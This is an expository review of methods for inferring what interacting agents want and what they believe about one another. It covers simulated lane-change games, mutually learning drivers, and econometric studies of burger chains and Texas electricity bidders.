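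With modest assumptions, though, observing drivers in other settings could help a great deal in interpreting their merges. A parked car doesn't reason, so the room drivers leave when they pass one reflects how much they care about safety, whatever their depth of reasoning. Their speed on an empty road similarly reveals how they trade progress against comfort. An observer who measured these reward weights, and assumed they stay the same in traffic, would then only need to infer depth from the merges.

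## A lane change: inferring what each driver thinks the other wants

The merging method let drivers reason to different depths but assumed they knew each other's rewards. *What Do Agents Think One Another Want?* (Khan et al., 2026; first posted August 2025) drops this assumption. An observer watches two simulated cars and infers four numbers: the position on the road each driver wants, and the position each driver thinks the other wants.

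The road has two lanes, each 2 m wide. Positions across it run from 0 m at the top edge to 4 m at the bottom edge. Both drivers want to be at 1.0 m, in the middle of the top lane. Car 1 is already there, and car 2 starts almost level with it, at 3.2 m. At every step, driver $i$ pays a cost of

$$(p^i - \theta^{i,i})^2 + 0.5\,\|v^i - v_d\|^2 + 0.1\,\|a^i\|^2,$$

where $p^i$ is the car's position across the road, $\theta^{i,i}$ the position its driver wants, $v^i$ its velocity, $a^i$ its acceleration and $v_d$ a preferred velocity of 2 m/s straight ahead. The cars must also stay at least 2 m apart. Their speeds are closer to walking than to driving, but Khan and colleagues expect ordinary speeds only to rescale the results.

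Two cars side by side in the middle of their lanes are exactly 2 m apart, so car 2 can't finish its lane change until one car is ahead of the other. But both drivers want to drive at 2 m/s. Whether either makes room depends on what each expects the other to do.

### One road, two hypothesised games

Write $\theta^{i,j}$ for what driver $i$ thinks driver $j$ wants. Driver 1 solves a hypothesised game with the targets $\theta^{1,1}$ and $\theta^{1,2}$, and driver 2 solves one with $\theta^{2,1}$ and $\theta^{2,2}$. Each solution contains a path for both cars. If $\hat{x}^{i,j}$ is the path that driver $i$ works out for car $j$, the cars actually follow

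$$x = \{\hat{x}^{1,1},\ \hat{x}^{2,2}\}.$$

The other two paths, $\hat{x}^{1,2}$ and $\hat{x}^{2,1}$, are only expectations, and the observer never sees them.

Suppose driver 1 thinks that driver 2 wants to stay in the bottom lane. In driver 1's solution, car 2 stays there, so driver 1 has no reason to open a gap. Driver 2 may be waiting for a gap that driver 1 doesn't intend to open. The mismatch can also be dangerous. Each driver's solution keeps the cars 2 m apart, but each car follows only its own driver's solution, so the cars may come closer than that.

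In level-2 inference, each of the $N$ agents solves its own game, and each game has $N$ sets of parameters, so there are $N^2$ sets in total, or 100 for ten drivers.

### Fitting the games to a record

The observer looks for the parameters whose combined paths lie closest to the recorded tracks $y^i$. The loss to minimise is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| y^i - \hat{x}^{i,i}(\theta^{i,1}, \dots, \theta^{i,N}) \big\|^2,$$

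where the comparison covers whatever the sensor measures, in this case the cars' positions. The algorithm works as follows.

1. The observer guesses all the parameters.
2. For each driver, a program solves the hypothesised game for an equilibrium.
3. The program keeps only that driver's own path from the solution and compares it with the recorded track.
4. It calculates how the path would change if each parameter in that driver's game changed slightly.
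5. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and returns to step 2 until the loss is small enough or it has used up its allotted steps.

The 2 m rule complicates step 2 because it is an inequality. At each moment, the rule has a multiplier, which measures how much a driver's objective would improve if the rule were slightly looser. Either the planned gap is exactly 2 m and the multiplier can be positive, or the gap is larger and the multiplier is zero. Problems with such either-or conditions are called mixed complementarity problems, and standard solvers exist for them. Step 4 differentiates the equilibrium conditions, much as the intersection method did when training its networks.

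The loss has a separate term for each driver, so a computer can handle the drivers in parallel. It also means that only car 1's track provides evidence about the numbers in driver 1's game. Under level-1 inference, the way car 2 avoids car 1 is also evidence of what driver 1 wants, because driver 2 is assumed to know what that is. A level-2 observer can't use car 2's behavior this way, since driver 2 may be mistaken. Level-2 inference therefore has more unknowns and less evidence about each.

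### Why the search can stop in the wrong place

Following the slope downhill reliably finds a minimum if the loss is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Khan and colleagues set out to prove that the level-2 loss is not convex even in linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their example, two sets of parameters have losses of 0.0612 and 0.6025, and they report a loss of 0.4041 at the midpoint, which is higher than the average of 0.332.

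These figures are distances between the predicted and actual controls, but the loss in the proposition is half the squared distance. Squaring and halving the figures gives 0.0019 and 0.1815 for the endpoints and 0.0816 for the midpoint. The midpoint's loss is then below the endpoints' average of 0.0917, so the example doesn't prove the proposition.

The proposition is true all the same, and a one-push version of the earlier cart game shows why. Two agents push a cart that starts 1 m from a mark, and agent $i$'s cost is $q_i x^2 + u_i^2$, where $x$ is the distance left after both have pushed and $u_i$ is its own push. In equilibrium, agent 1 pushes the cart by

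$$u_1 = \frac{q_1}{1 + q_1 + q_2}$$

metres. Suppose agent 1's true weight is 0.1 and it thinks agent 2's weight is 1, which the observer happens to know. Agent 1 then pushes 0.05 m. If the observer guesses 10 for agent 1's weight, the predicted push is 0.83 m and the squared error is 0.617. At the midpoint, 5.05, the predicted push is still 0.72 m and the squared error is 0.447, well above the average of 0 and 0.617.

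The loss is non-convex because the push levels off. Someone who cares a great deal about the mark pushes almost the whole way, and caring more changes the push very little. Level-1 inference has the same problem in this game, so the difficulty isn't specific to mistaken beliefs.

A non-convex loss can have a single minimum. The cart example has only one, and the slope always leads towards it, but the slope can be so gentle that the search hardly moves. If the observer starts at 10 and takes 40 steps with the step size that Khan and colleagues use in their driving test, the estimate only falls to about 9.9. The loss in the lane change may also have false minima. Khan and colleagues note that a lane-change game can have more than one equilibrium, and small adjustments to the parameters may not take the search from one explanation of the record to a very different one that fits better.

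An observer should therefore run the search from several starting points and compare the losses. If the searches reach different solutions with similar losses, the observer has no good reason to report only one.

Starting the search from more points doesn't help if a whole line of answers fits equally well. In the two-target game, the equally good estimates of an agent's own target and its belief lay on such a line. A search that starts with both at 3 ends at 0.6 and 1.8, the same values as the posterior mean when both priors were centred on 3. The starting guess therefore acts as an unintended prior.

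### Bounds on the error of level-1 inference

Khan and colleagues also try to show how badly level-1 inference must fit when agents are wrong about each other. In a linear-quadratic game, all the equilibrium conditions are linear, so one can write them as

$$M(\theta)\,z + S\,x_{\text{init}} = 0,$$

where $z$ lists all the states, controls and prices, $x_{\text{init}}$ is the starting state and $S$ is a fixed matrix. The matrix $M(\theta)$ contains the objectives. If agents have different ideas of the objectives, they have different matrices.

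The paper's upper bound is sound because a level-1 observer could always choose the agents' true objectives, so its best fit has at most the error those objectives give. That error is small if each agent's matrix $M(\Theta^i)$, built from its own objective and its beliefs, is close to the matrix for the true objectives. Slightly mistaken beliefs therefore cause only a small error, unless the equilibrium is very sensitive to the objectives.

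The lower bound is the one that would count against level-1 inference. It states that the level-1 loss is at least

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\sum_i \big\|E^i D^i z\big\|^2,$$

where $D^i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s matrix and a kind of average of all the agents' matrices, $s$ is the largest singular value of that average, and $E^i$ selects the rows for agent $i$'s controls.

The proof overestimates the smallest possible error because its minimisation leaves out the matrices $E^i$. It uses the single matrix that best matches every agent's whole solution, but the observer only has to match agent 1's controls in agent 1's solution and agent 2's controls in agent 2's. These are different rows, so one matrix could match both perfectly.

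The formula also has a separate problem, because the rows that $E^i$ selects are identical in every agent's matrix. These rows are the conditions that balance the effort of a push against its effect. They contain the penalty on effort and the laws of motion, but not the unknown objectives. Averaging therefore leaves them unchanged, which makes $E^i D^i$ zero, so the bound guarantees only that the level-1 loss is at least zero. The 2026 version still contains both the bound and its proof.

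No bound that depends only on how much the agents' beliefs differ could do better. Suppose the cart starts 10 m from the mark, and both agents have a weight of 1 but think the other's weight is 2. Each expects the other to push 5 m and pushes 2.5 m itself. A level-1 observer can explain this with zero loss by giving both agents a weight of ½. The agents are wrong about each other by a factor of two, and the observer's estimate is wrong by the same factor, but neither error can be detected from the fit.

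### A record that level-1 inference cannot explain

The case against level-1 inference rests on the simulated games mentioned earlier, not on the bound. In those games, level-1 inference fitted worse as the agents' beliefs diverged, while the level-2 loss stayed low. The games are simple enough that we can see what went wrong.

A point starts at (10, 10), and two agents can each push it twice, in any direction. Each agent only wants the two coordinates to be equal, which they already are, but thinks the other wants to bring both to zero. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to move both coordinates equally, which would keep them equal, so agent 2 never pushes. Khan and colleagues vary how strongly agent 1 thinks agent 2 cares about the second coordinate.

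If agent 1 thinks agent 2 cares twice as much about the second coordinate as about the first, it expects agent 2 to pull unevenly. To compensate, it pushes the first coordinate down and the second one up. Agent 2 doesn't pull unevenly, so agent 1's pushes move the point to about (9.57, 10.43) and create the inequality agent 1 wanted to avoid.

A level-1 observer must assume that agent 1 knew agent 2 would do nothing. Under that assumption, no objective of the permitted form makes agent 1's pushes worthwhile, so the observer can't fit both agents' behaviour. A level-2 observer can fit both because it can infer that agent 1 was preparing for a pull it wrongly expected.

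If agent 1 instead expects an even pull, neither agent pushes. They are still wrong about each other, but a level-1 observer can explain the record perfectly by concluding that neither cares about anything. The size of the mistake matters less than whether it leads to behaviour that would be pointless for an agent who knew the truth.

The simulations show that level-1 inference can fail, but the lower loss of level-2 inference is poor evidence that it recovers what agents think. Level-2 inference has 12 parameters to adjust in these games, while the record contains only eight numbers that the agents' objectives can influence, and agent 2's four are all zero, so many different beliefs must fit equally well.

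### Sixty-four lane changes

Khan and colleagues then simulated the lane change 64 times. Both drivers always aimed for 1.0 m, but the position that each thought the other wanted varied from 0.5 to 4.0 m. Each simulation lasted 15 seconds, and the drivers planned 1.5 seconds ahead and made a new plan every 0.3 seconds.

When both drivers were right about each other, car 2 changed lanes successfully. In many of the runs where they were wrong, car 2 still changed lanes early, though sometimes with an abrupt swerve. In others, the cars blocked each other for a while before car 2 changed lanes, and in some it never did. An observer therefore can't infer from a smooth lane change that the drivers understood each other.

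The simulated drivers never changed their beliefs about what the other wanted. A driver in a 15-second deadlock planned about 50 times, each time expecting the other car to head somewhere it had shown no sign of going. Real drivers would probably have changed their minds, so such deadlocks may last longer in the simulation than they would on the road.

### What the observer inferred during a deadlock

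Khan and colleagues show what an observer would have inferred during one run, in which the cars first blocked each other and car 2 then changed lanes. The observer measured the cars' positions ten times a second, with a typical error of 0.1 m in each direction. It repeatedly fitted the most recent 1.5 seconds of data, starting each new search from the previous answer.

| What the observer infers | True value | Early estimate | Later estimate |
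|---|---|---|---|
| What driver 1 wants | 1.0 m | About 2 m | About 1 m |
| What driver 2 wants | 1.0 m | About 2 m | About 1 m |
| What driver 1 thinks driver 2 wants | Towards the bottom edge | About 2 m | Towards the bottom edge, but short of the true value |
| What driver 2 thinks driver 1 wants | A mistaken value | About 2 m, then towards 1 m | The true, mistaken value |

Level-1 inference estimates only the quantities in the first two rows, and its estimates changed in much the same way as those from level-2 inference. Both methods' estimates of the drivers' objectives were wrong early on and became correct as the lane change went ahead. In this run, an observer who only wanted to know the objectives would have gained little from level-2 inference.

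The early level-2 explanation of the deadlock was also wrong. According to the estimates, both drivers wanted to be in the middle of the road, and each thought the other did too. These beliefs are consistent with the deadlock but did not cause it. Until about six seconds into the run, the estimate of what driver 2 thought driver 1 wanted even moved towards 1 m, the value it would have if driver 2 understood driver 1 correctly.

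Khan and colleagues attribute the wrong early explanation to the several minima that the loss can have. A simpler possibility is that the first few windows contained too little information to move the estimates away from their starting value of 2.0 m. Khan and colleagues chose this value, the middle of the road, because it represented the greatest uncertainty, and the early estimates were close to it. Starting the search at 1 m or 3 m would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the early estimates stayed near the new starting point, they would reflect the observer's initial guess more than the drivers' behaviour.

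The method's estimates became accurate only as the deadlock was ending, too late for a driverless car in the deadlock, which would need to know at once whether the other driver had misunderstood it. Khan and colleagues have in mind a city regulator who wants to improve traffic flow and could analyse recordings afterwards. The beliefs matter to a regulator even if both methods find the same objectives, because clearer signals might prevent a deadlock caused by a misunderstanding but would do little for drivers who understood each other and both refused to give way.

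### A belief that stops affecting behaviour

The estimate of what driver 1 thought driver 2 wanted moved toward the true value but never reached it. Khan and colleagues explain that the cars eventually got so far apart that the belief no longer affected driver 1's decisions.

Each driver's cost depends only on that driver's own position, velocity and acceleration, so the cars affect each other only through the 2 m rule. If driver 1's plan for the next 1.5 seconds keeps the cars more than 2 m apart, the rule has no effect, and driver 1 drives exactly as it would on an empty road. A wide range of beliefs about driver 2 would therefore produce the same path.

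The slope of the loss with respect to this belief is then zero, so the search does not change the estimate. On a graph, an estimate that has stopped moving for lack of evidence looks the same as one that has settled on the right answer. The observer can tell them apart by checking the slope, or by changing the belief and seeing whether the predicted path moves. A posterior would show the lack of evidence without a separate check, because it would stay wide, as it did for the driver stuck behind a slower car at the end of the intersection study.

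So the useful evidence about beliefs comes while the cars are in each other's way. A driver whose objective penalized closeness at every distance would reveal a little more, but the other car's influence would still fade as the gap grew.

### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulated drivers matched the observer's model. Their cost functions had the assumed form, with known weights on speed and effort, and only one number in each objective was unknown. The drivers and the observer's program also computed equilibria in the same way, so when a game has several equilibria, the observer is likely to find the one the driver computed. A real driver might act on a different equilibrium, and the observer would then have to explain the difference by changing its estimate of the driver's target or belief.

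Even with perfect data, the model would be limited because each driver assumes the other shares its view. Such a driver would have no reason to use an indicator, since it thinks the other driver already knows what the indicator would signal.

To allow for drivers who suspect a misunderstanding, an observer would also have to infer what each driver thinks the others believe. For $N$ agents, that adds $N(N-1)^2$ sets of parameters to the existing $N^2$. Two drivers would need six sets instead of four, and five drivers 105 instead of 25. Each extra layer of beliefs also affects behaviour less directly, so it would probably be even harder to infer from a record of the cars' positions.

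### Drivers who learn about each other

Soltanian and Zhang (2026), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*, study agents that revise their beliefs during the game. At every step, each agent observes the other's moves, estimates the other's objective and replans.

A common shortcut is for each agent to assume that the other already knows its objective. This is the level-1 assumption, made by a participant instead of an outside observer. Suppose driver A is aggressive, but driver B thinks A is cautious and drives boldly because it expects A to give way. A assumes B knows that A is aggressive, so it concludes that B must be very aggressive too. Like the level-1 observer of the two-target game, A attributes B's behaviour to B's objective when it resulted from B's false belief.

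Soltanian and Zhang's method replaces the assumption with an estimate. Let $\theta^A$ be A's objective, $\hat\theta^A_t$ what B currently thinks it is, and $\hat\theta^B_t$ what A currently thinks B's objective is. The shortcut predicts B's next move as $\pi^B(s_t;\, \hat\theta^B_t,\, \theta^A)$, where $s_t$ is the current state. Their method predicts it as

$$\pi^B(s_t;\ \hat\theta^B_t,\ \hat\theta^A_t).$$

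A compares the prediction with what B does and corrects $\hat\theta^B_t$. A also updates $\hat\theta^A_t$ as B would after seeing A's move, which requires A to know how B learns.

Soltanian and Zhang prove that their method converges in games where each agent's moves depend linearly on its own objective, if the corrections are small enough and the moves remain informative. With the shortcut, each agent's error feeds into the other's, and the estimates may fail to converge no matter how small the corrections are.

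They also simulated 300 encounters between two cars at an intersection, with randomly chosen levels of aggressiveness:

| What each driver does | Collisions in 300 runs | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the other's objective | 0 | 1.50 s |
| Assumes the other knows its own objective | 13 | 1.59 s |
| Models the other's learning | 4 | 1.60 s |
| Prepares for the worst possible opponent | 2 | 1.65 s |
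| Models the other's learning and signals its own objective | 0 | 1.50 s |

The drop from 13 collisions to four is unlikely to be due to chance. The tests used the same 300 pairs of drivers for both methods. Even if no pair collided under both, two equally safe methods would produce a result this favourable to the new one only about one time in 40.

The drivers in the last row signal their objectives through the way they drive. Each adds a penalty to its cost function for the other driver's error about its objective, so it sometimes makes a move that is slightly worse in itself but easier to interpret. Drivers who signalled accelerated and braked more, with an average control effort of 5.44 m/s² compared with 4.86 m/s² without signalling, but they crossed almost exactly as quickly as drivers who knew each other's objectives from the start. An observer who didn't know about the signalling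 could mistake the extra movement for part of what the driver wanted.

The method needs a fairly accurate model of how the other agent learns and what it believed at the start. In a simulated lane merge, each driver initially assumed the other was very cautious. When each driver's guess about the other's starting estimate was off by up to 70 per cent, the method still found the true objectives in all 50 runs, but it began to diverge with larger errors. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that how a person learns may be unknown, and leave inferring it to later work.

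An outside observer could use the same idea. Khan and colleagues' observer lets beliefs change from one window to the next, but treats them as fixed within each window and has no model of how they change. An observer that knew how drivers learn could calculate each driver's later beliefs from the driver's starting beliefs and what the driver saw. It could then fit the whole encounter at once, and use the informative moments when the cars were close together to work out what the drivers believed before and after. But if the observer were wrong about how drivers learn, the error would affect every estimate.

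### Older models of beliefs about beliefs

Hypergames, in which each player has its own subjective version of the game, are an older idea than level-2 inference. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) distinguishes first-level hypergames, in which players misperceive the game without realising it, from second-level hypergames, in which they also have beliefs about how each opponent sees the game. Khan and colleagues' "level-2" drivers are therefore in a first-level hypergame. Modelling a driver who signals because the other driver may have misunderstood requires a second-level hypergame.

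Models from artificial intelligence nest beliefs more deeply. In 1995, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee described agents that reason with models of other agents, which themselves contain models of others. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP, which adds uncertainty and learning. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that can't observe the state of the world directly and keeps probabilities over the possible states. In the interactive version, each possible state also includes a model of the other agent, which may itself be an interactive POMDP with one fewer layer of nesting.

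The agent assigns probabilities to these models and revises them after each observation. Khan and colleagues' drivers are each certain of one fixed belief, but they compute a full equilibrium in continuous motion, while the nesting in an interactive POMDP stops after a set number of layers. The added realism also makes an interactive POMDP harder to solve. Even an ordinary POMDP is intractable in general, and each layer adds to the difficulty.

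Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, avoid most of this computation by using an interactive POMDP only to track beliefs, without solving it for the best actions. They studied people who taught a computer program a rule for sorting cards into two bins. After the teacher placed each card, the program replied with a statement about its current guess at the rule. The teacher stopped when they believed the program had learned the rule.

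Teachers may be wrong about what the program has learned. For example, they tend to keep placing cards that illustrate the rule and overlook cards that would eliminate other possible rules. The program keeps several models of the teacher, some with such biases and some without, and gives more weight to those that predict the teacher's choices. If it estimates that the teacher is mistaken about what it has learned, it adds a correction to its reply. It might say that the teacher seems to want to convey that the rule concerns shape, but that the rule could still concern the cards' fill.

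Thirty people taught this program and two simpler ones that did not model the teacher. The simpler programs could also make two statements at a time, so that shorter replies wouldn't put them at a disadvantage. People chose more informative cards when they taught the program that tracked their beliefs. The difference appeared even after replies with a single statement, which had the same form in all three programs.

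This is evidence from real people that a program can usefully estimate what someone thinks it has learned. But the problem was easier than the lane change. The program could assume the teacher's objective, since teachers had agreed to teach the rule and earned a bonus for doing so efficiently. It also had direct access to what it had learned, so it only had to estimate what the teacher thought it had learned. An observer beside the road doesn't know what the drivers want or believe, and can't ask them.

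## Competing firms: separating payoffs from beliefs in market data

Economists who study competing firms have the same difficulty as the observer beside the road. A burger chain may stay out of a town because it couldn't make money there against a rival, or because it wrongly expects the rival to open. Level-2 inference tries to separate such explanations using behaviour alone. Of two studies of real markets, one also used a variable that should change a firm's expectations about its rival but not the firm's own profit, and the other also measured firms' costs.

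### One equation and three unknowns

Suppose a chain gains $\alpha$ from opening an outlet in a town if its rival doesn't operate there, and $\delta$ less if the rival does. It believes the rival will operate there with probability $b$. If it chooses by the logit formula with a temperature of 1, then

$$Q = \log\frac{P(\text{open})}{P(\text{stay out})} = \alpha - \delta b.$$

An economist can estimate $Q$ from many similar towns, but that gives one equation for three unknowns. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) shows that the same problem arises for many decisions, including prices and investment. Economists have usually solved it by assuming equilibrium, so that $b$ equals how often the rival actually operates. A firm with mistaken beliefs then appears to have different payoffs.

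### A variable that changes only the belief

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that a variable has no direct effect on the outcome of interest. Here the variable $z$ affects the rival's payoff but not the firm's own.

1. A change in $z$ changes how often the rival operates.
2. The firm can see $z$, so it may change its belief $b$.
3. The firm's own payoffs, $\alpha$ and $\delta$, stay the same. If the firm behaves differently in towns with different values of $z$, its belief must differ.
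4. Comparing two values of $z$ gives the change in belief multiplied by the unknown $\delta$. Comparing three values gives two such changes, and dividing one by the other removes $\delta$:

$$\frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{Q_1 - Q_3} = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{b_1 - b_3}.$$

The right-hand side contains only beliefs. The temperature cancels too, so the observer doesn't need to know how noisy the firm's choices are. If the firm's beliefs are correct, the ratio must equal the same ratio computed from the rival's actual frequencies. This equality is the test for unbiased beliefs, and it must hold for every firm in equilibrium.

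As an example with invented numbers, let $z$ be the number of outlets the rival had in a town last year, and let $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 2$. The last three columns show how often the firm opens, depending on its beliefs.

| Rival's outlets last year | Rival operates this year | Firm has correct beliefs | Firm believes 40%, 50% and 90% | Firm believes 30%, 50% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 69% | 55% | 60% |
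| One | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 90% | 31% | 31% | 40% |

The rival's frequencies give a ratio of 0.5, as do correct beliefs. The firm that overestimates the rival in towns without an outlet has a ratio of 0.2, so it fails the test.

The firm in the last column passes, although it is wrong in two of the three kinds of town. It underestimates every change in the rival's behaviour by half, and an error of this kind doesn't change the ratio. An economist who took the result as proof that the firm's beliefs were correct would estimate $\delta$ at 1 instead of 2, and would therefore underestimate the harm from competition.

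To recover the beliefs themselves, the economist must already know them for two values of $z$. Suppose the economist knows that the firm in the fourth column has correct beliefs in towns where the rival had one or two outlets. The firm's choices there give $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 2$, so its 55 per cent in the remaining towns implies a belief of 40 per cent.

### Burger chains in Britain

*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) applies this approach to McDonald's and Burger King in the early years of the British fast-food industry. The excluded variable is the rival's network of outlets in the previous year.

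Because an outlet earns money for years, some variables that would work for a single decision don't work here. Aguirregabiria gives the example of a rival's wages. High wages this year usually mean high wages next year, so they affect the firm's future profits whatever the rival does now. The rival's outlets last year affect its choice this year, because keeping an outlet costs less than opening one. But once the rival's outlets this year are known, last year's should have no further effect on the firm's profits, now or later.

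In their 2012 working paper, Aguirregabiria and Magesan fixed the beliefs that the ratio leaves open by assuming that each chain had correct beliefs about markets near its rival's existing outlets. They placed no restriction on its beliefs about more distant markets. The assumption is plausible but hard to check. An economist who made it about the firm in the last column of the table would get the wrong payoffs and conclude that the firm's beliefs were correct everywhere. Aguirregabiria and Magesan mention that reported beliefs could be used instead.

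McDonald's and Burger King reacted to each other very differently. In a 2019 version of his paper, Aguirregabiria writes that McDonald's considered how many outlets Burger King had in a market when deciding whether to open another of its own. Burger King was much less likely to open where it already had outlets, but the number of McDonald's outlets made almost no difference to its decision. He argues that standard equilibrium models of firms selling substitutes can't explain this. Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence of biased beliefs, and found that assuming equilibrium beliefs makes competition look less harmful than it is.

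The main threat to this result is that the rival's old outlets may affect the firm's own expected profit. Burger King might see a McDonald's as evidence that a town has plenty of customers. Toivanen and Waterson (2001), in *Market Structure and Entry*, studied the same British industry between 1991 and 1995 and found that one chain's presence in a market made the other more likely to open an outlet there. Learning about demand could explain this finding. It could also offset the harm from competition, so Burger King would appear to ignore McDonald's even if it predicted McDonald's decisions perfectly.

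Established outlets might also compete harder than new ones. In the example, suppose two established outlets cost the firm an extra 0.4. A firm with correct beliefs would then have a ratio of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and with a large enough sample, the test would wrongly reject the hypothesis that its beliefs are correct.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan's defence is that profit depends on the outlets open this year, while last year's matter only through the cost of opening new ones. That is a reasonable model of costs, but it doesn't address the possibility that chains learn about demand from a rival's outlets. The evidence of biased beliefs therefore depends on the assumption that the chains already knew how much demand each town had.

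### Electricity bids and measured costs

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, studied a market where they could calculate firms' costs. Texas electricity firms schedule their production a day ahead, and an auction then balances supply and demand for each hour. Each firm states how much it would supply at each price, and all receive the same market price.

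The researchers calculated the cost of each firm's running generators from their fuel use, fuel prices, maintenance costs and pollution permits. They studied 12 firms in 99 auctions, all for 6 pm on weekdays between August 2002 and January 2003. By then, firms had been bidding in the market for a year.

A firm that offers more power pushes the price down, and by how much depends on its rivals. If $m$ is how many more megawatts the rivals would supply when the price rises by $1, the firm's best offer $S$ at price $p$ satisfies

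$$p - c = \frac{S - q}{m},$$

where $c$ is its marginal cost, the cost of one more megawatt, and $q$ is the amount it has already contracted to deliver. Take a firm with a cost of $20 and no contracts. At a price of $25, it should offer 200 MW if it expects $m$ to be 40, but only 50 MW if it expects 10.

An economist who knows the cost can therefore infer the firm's expectation from its bid. Without cost data, the same bid could reflect different expectations. The firm that expects 10 offers 10 MW more for every extra dollar, but a firm that expects 40 would make the same bid at every price if its marginal cost started at $20 and rose by 7.5 cents with each megawatt. Hortaçsu and colleagues point out that some cost function can always explain the observed bids.

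The contracts are secret, so the researchers inferred $q$ as the quantity at which a firm's bid crosses its cost curve. They therefore still used the firm's behaviour to infer part of its payoff.

### Depth and the size of the firm

Many firms bid as if their rivals would hardly respond to price. To explain this, Hortaçsu and colleagues used a cognitive hierarchy. A depth-0 firm supplies its contracted amount at any price. A depth-1 firm expects the other 11 firms to do the same, so it thinks $m$ is small and offers little power. Deeper firms expect their rivals to respond more to price, so they offer more.

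They let a firm's average depth depend on its size. The smallest firm, about a ninth the size of the largest, had roughly a 50 per cent chance of being at depth 0, a 35 per cent chance of being at depth 1 and a 10 per cent chance of being at depth 2. Larger firms reasoned more deeply, and only the largest came close to bidding as equilibrium predicts. The method can't measure high depths precisely, since the predicted bids for depths 4 and 5 are almost the same.

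The effect of firm size may reflect differences in staff. When the researchers controlled for whether a firm's trading managers had a degree in economics, business or finance, the coefficient on size fell from 14.6 to 3.1. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 firms and the information on managers came mainly from online profiles. In interviews, the researchers found that large firms had trading floors and specialised software, while small firms often relied on staff who knew more about running power plants than about trading. They treat depth of reasoning as an "as-if" description of such differences, whereas laboratory guessing games try to measure people's reasoning ability.

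The cognitive hierarchy model explained 67 per cent of the variation in profits, compared with 49 per cent for a model in which each firm responds perfectly to its rivals' actual bids. The researchers had fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to the same bids, which probably gave it some advantage. But when they left out a two-month period and predicted it from the rest, the gap widened, with the models explaining 56 and 25 per cent respectively.

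One could object that the researchers took their choice of depth 0 from the data, since the firms with nearly vertical bids earned the smallest share of their potential profits. The researchers reply that the obvious alternatives fit worse. For instance, if depth-0 firms bid their marginal cost, no depth would produce bids as steep as the small firms' bids. Pakes (2017), discussing an early version of the paper, noted that the researchers had to make detailed assumptions that nobody had tested empirically, but thought that research on this issue had to start somewhere.

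### A nuclear outage as a second test

The researchers left out two months, October and November 2002, when an outage cut nuclear output by about 2,300 MW. The outage gave firms reason to expect a smaller response from their rivals, and therefore to bid more steeply. It is close to an exclusion restriction, because it should affect a firm's bid through the firm's expectations once the economist allows for changes in the firm's own costs.

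Before the outage, the three largest firms offered about 73 MW more for each extra dollar. This fell by 48 MW during the outage, or by 19 MW after allowing for their own costs and for lasting differences between the firms. The three smallest firms had offered only 1.3 MW more per dollar, and this did not fall, although they did respond to changes in their own costs. A fall in the same proportion as the large firms' would have been easy to detect.

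### Could the small firms have had hidden costs?

If the researchers missed a real cost, a firm that bid sensibly might look naive. Hortaçsu and colleagues reply that a fixed error in the measured cost would shift the whole cost curve up or down, whereas they found bids that were too steep. Their reply doesn't address a hidden cost that rises with output, like the 7.5 cents in the example.

The outage doesn't rule out such a cost either. If steeply rising costs were keeping a small firm's offer at 1.3 MW per dollar, even halving its rivals' response from 40 to 20 MW per dollar would change the offer by only about 0.04 MW per dollar.

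However, the hidden cost would have to rise by about 75 cents with each megawatt, so the fortieth megawatt would cost about $30 more than the first. That seems implausible for generators that were already running. Industry officials also told the researchers that changing output at short notice had no meaningful cost, and small firms' generators could generally adjust at least as fast for their size as large firms' could.

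The researchers also considered other motives. Extrapolating to a full year, they estimated that bidding well instead of staying out of the auction was worth between $4.3 million and $37.4 million to each firm, which should have covered the cost of a trading team. Collusion is unlikely because many small firms sold nothing extra, so the large firms would have had to pay them secretly to stay out. A simple rule based on public bid data from three days earlier would have increased profits for every firm except the largest.

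### What shallow reasoning cost

When small firms asked too much for power that was cheap to produce, the grid had to buy from more expensive plants. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated how production costs in the auction would change if firms reasoned more deeply or merged, assuming that a merged firm would reason as deeply as the larger of the two firms.

| Simulated change | Cost when the grid needs extra power | Cost when the grid needs less power |
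|---|---|---|
| Six smallest firms reach the median firm's depth | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| Firms above the median reach the largest firm's depth | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Smallest and largest firms merge | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest firms merge | +10.3% | +10.4% |
| Two largest firms merge | +18.4% | +48.7% |

According to the paper's introduction, improving the less sophisticated firms yields a gain of 9 to 16 per cent. A merger gives the combined firm more power over the price, which raises costs, but it can also put a poorly run bidding operation under better management. In the simulations, the second effect was larger only when the largest firm took over the smallest.

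These savings apply only to the auction, which handled just 2 to 5 per cent of the electricity traded. They also depend on the measured costs. If small firms had hidden costs, making them supply more would save less than the table shows, and possibly nothing.

### Expectations that change

Aguirregabiria and Magesan needed a variable that affects only the rival's payoff, and two places where beliefs are correct, but they didn't need to measure profits or assume a theory of how firms form beliefs. Hortaçsu and colleagues had measured payoffs, so they could calculate beliefs directly from choices. They needed the cognitive hierarchy only to explain where those beliefs came from and to predict what would happen if the beliefs changed.

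Firms may also correct their beliefs over time. Aguirregabiria describes research by Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes on a newly deregulated British electricity market, where bids varied widely in the first year and became very stable after three years, although demand and costs had hardly changed. In Texas, Hortaçsu and colleagues found almost no learning over the six months they studied. Data from a new market may therefore mix several sets of beliefs. The exclusion restriction can still be used, because it holds however firms learn, but it reveals only what a firm expects its rival to do now, not in later years.

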